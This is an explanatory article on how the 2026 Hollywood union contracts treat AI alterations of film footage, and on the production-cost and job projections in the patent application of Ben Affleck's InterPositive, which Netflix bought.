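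The lack of a limit matters because the union won't catch or win every case:

expected cost of a violation = chance that the union wins × damages

If an actor would have earned $1,200 and the union has a 50% chance of detecting and proving a violation, damages capped at the actor's pay would cost the producer $600 on average, which is less than hiring the actor. Damages would have to exceed $2,400 for breaking the rule to cost more on average than hiring the actor.

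### Directors and writers

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) announced on 26 June that its members had "overwhelmingly" ratified their contract (DGA, 2026). The contract renews the guild's 2023 AI terms, which require the director to be a person and forbid employers from using generative AI on a film's creative elements without consulting the director.

Feature directors also have older rights that cover AI repairs. The producer has to tell them the date, time and place of every post-production operation and let them attend, according to the DGA's summary of the 2023 agreement. The producer must consider their advice in good faith but doesn't have to take it. The director's deal memo has to name whoever has final authority over the cut.

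Directors have more power while they prepare their own cut, because nobody may interfere. For a cinema film, they get ten weeks or one day for every two days of scheduled shooting, whichever is longer. The kitchen film's director gets ten weeks, since half of its 40-day schedule is only 20 days. An executive who wants a brighter kitchen can't impose the change during that time, but could order it afterwards if they had final authority and had consulted the director.

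In its list of highlights, the guild describes its main AI gain in 2026 as "Director's control over AI-generated footage" (DGA, 2026). DGA's guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), explains the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. This suggests that directors have the same authority over a generated close-up as over a filmed one, but it doesn't appear to give them a new veto after their cut.

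While negotiating to hire a director, studios must also disclose how they plan to use AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. That may be more useful than a later consultation because the director can still ask for better terms or turn down the job.

In April, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) voted 4,282 to 456 to ratify its contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract keeps the writers' 2023 AI protections and adds terms on licensing scripts to AI systems, Screen Daily reported. One of the 2023 protections requires companies to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their current and planned uses of generative AI, according to the contract text from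 WGA (2026).

Those meetings could be a good way to learn what Netflix does with InterPositive's tools, though confidentiality agreements may stop the guild from publishing the answers. The contract's list of signatories includes no company with Netflix in its name, but Netflix could have signed separately or through a company with another name. ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* listed Netflix in 2024 among the companies the AMPTP represents.

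### A gap for training on dailies

All three 2026 contracts have a clause on AI training, but none seems to cover a film-specific model. In the actors' contract, a producer has to notify the union of a deal to train AI on performances only if

- the buyer is an outside company,
- the producer receives payment, and
- the AI system is "public-facing" and on commercial sale.

The writers' clause sets nearly the same conditions for scripts. Netflix owns InterPositive and offers the tools only to its own filmmakers, so training on a Netflix production's dailies doesn't meet those conditions. Even if an independent company supplied the footage and was paid for it, the software still wouldn't be sold to the public.

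The DGA's version requires notice when an employer licenses a director's work to train a system that creates new work, according to the Miami Herald. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the DGA's version as covering "commercial" systems in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, so it probably leaves the same gap.

Where the actors' and writers' clauses apply, they give the unions notice and a meeting, but no veto or fixed payment. The studios also refused to share revenue from public AI models, arguing that such licences weren't yet a tangible source of income, TheWrap reported. SAG-AFTRA told members after the 2023 contract that it could revisit AI training if courts and the Copyright Office found that training required consent. For now, an actor who wants to keep their close-ups out of a model would probably need a clause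 in their own contract.

### Crew and effects artists

The crew union, IATSE, has a separate contract with the producers that runs until 2027 (IATSE, 2024). It covers many of the people whose work InterPositive's tools affect most directly, including cinematographers, editors and lighting crews.

The best-known AI term in the IATSE deal is that nobody has to provide prompts that would displace another covered worker, as the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal* (2024) reported. This could protect a colourist whose producer wants them to relight scenes so that the production needs fewer electricians, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone else from providing the prompts. It is also unclear whether clicking on a wire or choosing "relight" from a menu counts as a prompt. Affleck's insistence that his tools aren't about text prompting could support an argument that the term doesn't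 cover them, though he probably didn't intend that.

Crew members can ask their employer for a consultation about AI, and employers can't outsource AI work to non-union labour, according to Variety. Older terms on severance and retraining apply when someone loses their job because of technology. Bleeding Cool reported that employers need separately signed consent to scan a crew member and can't make it a condition of employment, a stronger protection than actors have. None of these terms gives a cinematographer a veto over changes to the image.

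Many visual effects artists aren't covered by even this contract. Most of those at outside effects companies in the United States have no IATSE agreement, and the American contract generally doesn't cover artists in London, Montreal or Mumbai. IATSE has organised some effects workers whom studios employ directly, including at Marvel and Disney. On the kitchen film, though, the person who used to erase wires probably has the weakest claim to be consulted about software that does it.

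### Three changes to one close-up

Suppose an outside company is making the kitchen film for Netflix, and all these contracts apply. After the shoot, the software relights the sister's close-up to match the two o'clock take. The director then wants a wider frame than the camera recorded, so the software adds wallpaper, the table and her hands. Finally, it adds three removal men carrying furniture down the hall behind her.

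The relighting needs Netflix's written approval because the shot will be in the finished film. The producer also has to consult the director. The actress probably can't refuse, since the relighting doesn't alter what she performed. But if the new light makes her look sinister, she could argue that the producers have changed her performance. Netflix's guidance warns that subtle changes to tone or intent may raise legal concerns, according to Cineuropa. She would need Netflix to act on that warning, though.

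Widening the frame raises no new question about consent if the model adds only wallpaper, but it can if the model also generates the actress's hands. The producers can say the result stays within what she performed if her hands rest on the table, as they do in her other takes, but they probably need her consent if the model generates clenched hands that her script didn't mention.

The removal men are the most uncertain case. If the production films three background actors, the usual hiring rules apply. If it uses replicas of real background actors, it needs their consent when the new use goes beyond the work they did. If the model invents the men, they may count as synthetics, but the Association of Talent Agents' summary doesn't specify whether the rule on synthetics covers background figures.

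The men could easily fit the definition. At ten metres from a 50 mm lens, each man's head is about 125 pixels tall. With the focus on the sister at two metres, each point on the head blurs across nearly 60 pixels, so the faces are unrecognisable but the figures are plainly human. If the men did fit the definition, the producer would have to justify creating them when the production could hire real people for a day.

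| Change | Who must be told or consulted | Who must consent | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relighting her face | Netflix and the director | Netflix | Netflix and whoever has final cut |
| Adding wallpaper and the table | Netflix and the director | Netflix | Netflix and whoever has final cut |
| Giving her hands a new gesture | Netflix, the director and the actress | Netflix and probably the actress | Netflix, whoever has final cut and probably the actress |
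| Inventing the removal men | Netflix, the director and perhaps SAG-AFTRA | Netflix | Netflix and whoever has final cut; SAG-AFTRA may be able to bargain and seek damages |

If Netflix also has final cut, it can approve the first two changes over the director's objections. The cinematographer can request a consultation about any of the four changes, but they don't require the cinematographer's agreement.

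### Whether the terms go far enough

The unions' leaders defend the contracts. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called the AI terms "a fundamental improvement" in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. He expects bargaining over a synthetic performer to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the schedule. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but he thinks the uncertainty will deter studios because they can't predict what an arbitrator will decide.

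The union had been expected to seek something simpler, a payment equal to an actor's wages whenever a production used a synthetic performer. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The AMPTP says the final contracts brought "substantial gains" for guild members and more stability for the business. Both sides had just negotiated these deals, so neither had much reason to point out their weaknesses.

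Ivy Kagan Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the synthetics rule lays the groundwork for more concrete terms in the next negotiation. In Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), she also praised the IATSE contract for stopping employers from making one worker use AI to displace another.

Much of the public debate has been about Tilly Norwood, a wholly AI-generated actress, but InterPositive's tools are more likely to test the exception for altering real performances. Under that exception, a producer can decide that a change is within the script and never tell the actor. The actor may not notice the change until the film comes out, and may be unable to prove it even then. Productions must still give the notices their contracts require, even though Affleck has refused to list the AI uses in *Animals*. A record of every AI change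 would make those contracts much easier to enforce.

The Creators Coalition on AI, which Affleck has joined, asks for more than the contracts provide. Its commitments cover four areas: transparency, consent and payment for the use of people's work and data; job protection and transition plans for workers; safeguards against misuse and deepfakes; and protecting human creativity. To meet the first, InterPositive would have to name its base model and show that the people whose work trained it agreed and were paid. But the coalition is a voluntary group without a bargaining agreement, so it can't take Affleck or Netflix to arbitration if they don't comply.

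## Production costs and film jobs

Effects artists at outside companies have the weakest claim to be consulted about InterPositive's tools, and Affleck projected in a patent application he filed in November 2024 that those tools would halve the cost of their work. Deadline reviewed the application and reported on it on 1 April 2026, less than four weeks after Netflix announced its purchase of InterPositive, according to Ground News' *Before Netflix Deal, Ben Affleck's AI Firm Set Aggressive Production Cost-Cutting Targets* (2026).

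### The savings in the patent application

The application's main figure is a saving of "at least 10% to 20%", which it calls conservative. Moneywise applies this to below-the-line costs, while Beverly Boy applies it to total production costs. Moneywise is probably right, since it quotes Deadline's report directly, and Storytellers and Silicon's *The Other Compression* also applies the figure to below-the-line costs.

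In the application's worked example, a below-the-line budget of $32.1 million falls by $7 million, or about 22%, which is slightly above the 10 to 20% range. A $7 million saving would also be 10 to 20% of the total budget of any film that costs between $35 million and $70 million, so the example fits Beverly Boy's reading too.

The percentages for individual departments are much larger. Press accounts don't give the example's dollar amounts for each department, so the figures below are invented to show how the cuts could add up to $7 million.

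| Department | Cost before ($m) | Projected cut | Saving ($m) | Cost after ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | 6.0 | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Extra units away from the main location | 3.5 | 40% | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Background actors and stand-ins | 1.5 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Set dressing | 2.0 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Art department | 2.5 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| All other below-the-line costs | 16.6 | none | 0 | 16.60 |
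| Total | 32.1 | 22% | 7.00 | 25.10 |

The last department row may understate the losses for the rest of the crew. Beverly Boy also lists a 20% cut in the shooting schedule "on day one". On the kitchen film, that would reduce 40 days to 32, and the gaffer and grips would lose eight days' pay even if no software altered their lighting.

The application also estimates that a 20% cut in the cost of original productions would save the whole industry $8.43 billion to $16.86 billion, based on the $140.5 billion that major companies spent on content in 2022. Since 20% of the full amount would be $28.1 billion, the estimate seems to count only 30 to 60% of the spending as original production. Moneywise applies the 20% to Netflix's entire budget of roughly $18 billion a year and gets more than $3.5 billion, as if the whole budget were below-the-line costs. If half the budget were below-the-line costs,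 the saving would be $1.8 billion.

These figures are all projections by a company that wanted customers, and patent examiners don't audit budgets. The application suggests that AI providers could charge "a fraction of the cost savings as their fee". A fee of a quarter of the savings on the example film would be $1.75 million, so InterPositive had a reason to make the savings look large.

Storytellers and Silicon points out that these projections are not audited results, but argues that the price Netflix paid shows how likely Netflix thought they were to come true. The price is weak evidence of that, because the purchase could pay off even if the projections were several times too high. Netflix would recover its $587 million by saving $7 million on each of 84 films, but also by saving $1 million on each of 587 titles, and it had already used generative AI on about 300 titles by July.

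### "More human work"

In Netflix's video about the sale, Affleck promised more choice, more opportunity and more episodes of people's favourite shows. Moneywise quoted him as adding, "You're getting more human work." He seems to be talking to viewers, so he may have meant that they would see more work by humans, or work that feels more human. Moneywise's headline presents the remark as a prediction of the company's effects, and many film workers would hear it as a promise of jobs.

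Netflix's executives also play down the savings. Bela Bajaria told Affleck on camera that "it's not really about cheaper, it's really about better". Ted Sarandos said in 2024 that making content 10% better is a bigger business than making it 50% cheaper, according to The Next Web (2026). In Netflix's written announcement, Bajaria says new tools shouldn't replace the work of "writers, directors, actors, and crews". That is hard to reconcile with a 40% cut in set dressing, but Netflix didn't write the patent application and is free to use the software for other purposes.

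Affleck was blunter before he announced InterPositive. On 13 November 2024, the month he filed the application, he spoke at an investment conference with Gerry Cardinale, whose firm reportedly backed the company. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business. They are in trouble," he said, according to CNBC's transcript. He said AI would "hammer that space" and already was, and that maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something. Cardinale predicted more original content at half the cost, with "dislocations along the way".

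Affleck also explained the argument behind "more human work" in more detail than he has since. He expected AI to eventually cut production costs by 30%, which he said should "spur more production". He argued that if demand and spending stay the same, competing studios should make more shows. His example was getting two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one.

With constant spending, a 30% cut pays for 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as many shows. (Two seasons for the price of one would take a 50% cut.) But earlier in the same interview, Affleck said that spending had fallen by 20 to 25% since the 2023 strikes. With that reduction, the increase is only 7 to 14%:

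0.75 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.07 and 0.80 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14

Studios would make slightly more shows, with a fifth to a quarter less money to pay everyone who works on them.

### How many more films it would take

If a department's cost per film falls by a share c, then

films needed to keep its total income level = 1 / (1 − c) × films before

Halving the cost of effects therefore requires twice as many films, and a 70% cut for background actors requires 3.3 times as many.

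Suppose Affleck is right that spending will stay constant, and a studio puts all its savings into more films. With another $15 million for writers, directors, producers and lead actors, the film in the earlier table used to cost $47.1 million and now costs $40.1 million. The money that paid for 100 such films would now pay for about 117.

| Department | Films needed to keep its income level | Change in its total income with 117 films |
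|---|---|---|
| Background actors and stand-ins | 333 | −65% |
| Visual effects | 200 | −41% |
| Set dressing | 167 | −30% |
| Extra units | 167 | −30% |
| Art department | 143 | −18% |
| Everyone else, including writers, directors and lead actors | 100 | +17% |

The effects department loses two-fifths of its income even though the studio keeps none of the savings. Leaving out the $15 million for writers, directors and stars only slightly increases the number of films the studio could make, to 128, still far short of 200. The extra income goes to everyone whose work the software doesn't make cheaper.

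If spending stays constant, it also can't produce more paid work overall, because the money only moves around and some of it will go to computing instead of wages. More paid work would require more revenue. Affleck suggested at the conference that some could come from viewers paying $30 for a custom episode of *Succession*. He hoped this income could replace DVD sales, whose loss he said took 15 to 20% out of the film economy. Making such an episode would employ hardly anyone, but the income could pay for other productions. He also said there should be "negotiated rights".

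Effects artists would do better if productions used the savings to ask for more effects. If the cost per shot halves and the director orders twice as many shots, the effects budget stays at $6 million. The effects saving in the patent application then disappears, and the example film saves $4 million instead of $7 million. Bajaria's "better" is more reassuring for effects artists than Affleck's "more episodes", provided that Netflix means it and spends the money on the picture.

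### What has happened so far

There is some evidence on costs from 2025 and 2026, but much less on jobs. Sarandos gave the example of 17 minutes of documentary footage that cost half the usual amount. This matches the application's figure for effects, but it is only one project, and Netflix hasn't tied it to InterPositive.

George Strompolos, who runs the AI studio Promise, thinks films that combine human actors with AI could cost 20 to 50% less than conventional ones, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood's Traditional Production Model*. For the horror film *Touch Grass*, Promise generated a meadow around an actor in real time, so the crew could change locations without rebuilding the set. Strompolos has a commercial interest in this method, but the example makes a 40% cut in set dressing easier to imagine.

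Lake (2025) found more doubt among industry veterans, who expected AI to make production more efficient but not much cheaper, because competition between streaming services keeps pushing budgets up. If they are right, fewer people will lose work, but little money will be left for extra films.

Netflix, at least, doesn't seem to be cutting its content budget. Moneywise put its annual content spending at about $18 billion, and a July headline in Fortune gave a projected $20 billion. The figures may not cover the same spending, and a larger budget can pay for more expensive shows instead of more shows. Still, Affleck's assumption of constant spending seems more plausible for Netflix than it did for the industry in 2024.

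Sarandos also told investors in July 2025 that AI had made possible a building collapse that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* could not have afforded by conventional methods. No effects company lost that job, since the production would not have ordered it otherwise. If this case is typical, the number of effects shots could grow quickly.

Netflix and Promise describe savings but give no headcounts. Netflix has apparently not disclosed how many artists worked on the 17 minutes, or how many would have worked on them without AI. The Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, which represent artists, commissioned a survey that addressed jobs more directly, though it predates the current tools. *Ben Affleck says AI can't 'replace human beings making films'* (Berger, 2024) reported that three-quarters of the 300 entertainment leaders surveyed said AI had supported eliminating, reducing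 or consolidating jobs at their companies. The survey doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, because a company that cut one job counts the same as a company that cut a hundred.

Even a good count of effects jobs would be hard to interpret. Suppose employment fell by 35% while production spending fell by 25%. If jobs had fallen in proportion to spending, 75 of every 100 would have remained instead of 65. The additional ten losses could be due to AI or to studios sending work to countries with lower wages or better tax credits. InterPositive's share would be especially small so far because, according to Netflix in March, the tools weren't ready for every production.

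### Who keeps control and who loses work

The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* makes the sharpest objection to the guardrails. It argues that Affleck's recent statements express much concern for "creators", but that he seems to use the word only for jobs he has held himself, such as writing, directing and acting in lead roles. The savings come from other workers, who also use judgment in their jobs and whom he rarely mentions. He also stopped talking about costs as his company became better known, according to the article.

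The patent application's plan to recruit "ambassadors" among directors supports this objection. Beverly Boy links the plan to overcoming the industry's resistance. Camera companies often ask respected users to recommend their products, and there is nothing sinister about that, but directors can influence whether a production adopts the software. A guardrail that keeps them in charge removes their main reason to refuse. Set dressers may lose work, but the guardrail doesn't protect them and the plan doesn't recruit ambassadors among them.

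Kimberly Owczarski, who studies media franchises at Texas Christian University, told NPR that Affleck's status as a star, filmmaker and producer gives "substantial weight" to his promotion of responsible AI.

Ben Affleck told CNBC that while making *Gone Girl*, he asked its director, David Fincher, what all the people standing around were doing there, since "there's about ten of us making this movie". He also said that his production company gives production assistants, gaffers and construction workers bonuses in proportion to their salaries if a film does well, and that executives should accept cuts too. A similar bonus from the savings on effects would answer part of the objection, but neither he nor Netflix seems to have offered one.

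Of the groups facing large job cuts, only background actors had a union that tried to remove the financial incentive for the cuts. According to Duke University, the businessman Kevin O'Leary said in October 2025 that AI extras could save millions of dollars, and SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator wanted penalties that would cancel such savings. The final contract has no fixed penalty of that kind. Moneywise notes that the actors' protections don't cover effects workers, and says there are more than two million of them. That figure seems far too high for people who do rotoscoping, compositing and other effects work, and may include everyone whose job depends on film and television.

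### Cheaper films and earlier machines

Affleck's best reply is that lower costs let new people make films. At the conference, he said AI would help those who want to make the next *Good Will Hunting*, the 1997 drama he wrote with Matt Damon. By his account, that film cost $12 million, including $5 million for Robin Williams. If the application's 22% saving applied to the other $7 million, it would come to about $1.5 million, or 13% of the total. The real saving would probably be smaller, because he and Damon designed the film around people talking in rooms, and the largest projected cuts are for effects and extras.

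A small science-fiction film would benefit much more. If it needs $2 million of effects and its producers can raise only $1 million for them, halving the cost would let them make the film and create jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist. But Netflix keeps InterPositive's tools for its own productions, so independent filmmakers will have to wait for other companies to sell something similar.

Affleck also presents AI as the latest in a long line of inventions. The announcement mentions the switch to digital, motion capture and virtual production, and in October he called AI "another form of computing", The A.V. Club reported. Film history partly supports this view. Digital effects created much of the compositing and cleanup work that his software now does, and few people in 1980 could have predicted how many artists that work would employ.

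The same change closed most of the film laboratories that made interpositives. The technicians who handled the negatives did not automatically become compositors, because the new jobs required different skills and were often in other companies and cities.

AI will create jobs too. Beverly Boy expects crews to need people who can capture depth scans on set, and someone has to run the models and check the results. But if the projected 50% cut in effects costs is a net figure, the remaining half already includes those people's pay. The department can return to its old size only if productions order more effects. If orders grew by 10% a year after the cost halved, they would take a little over seven years to double.
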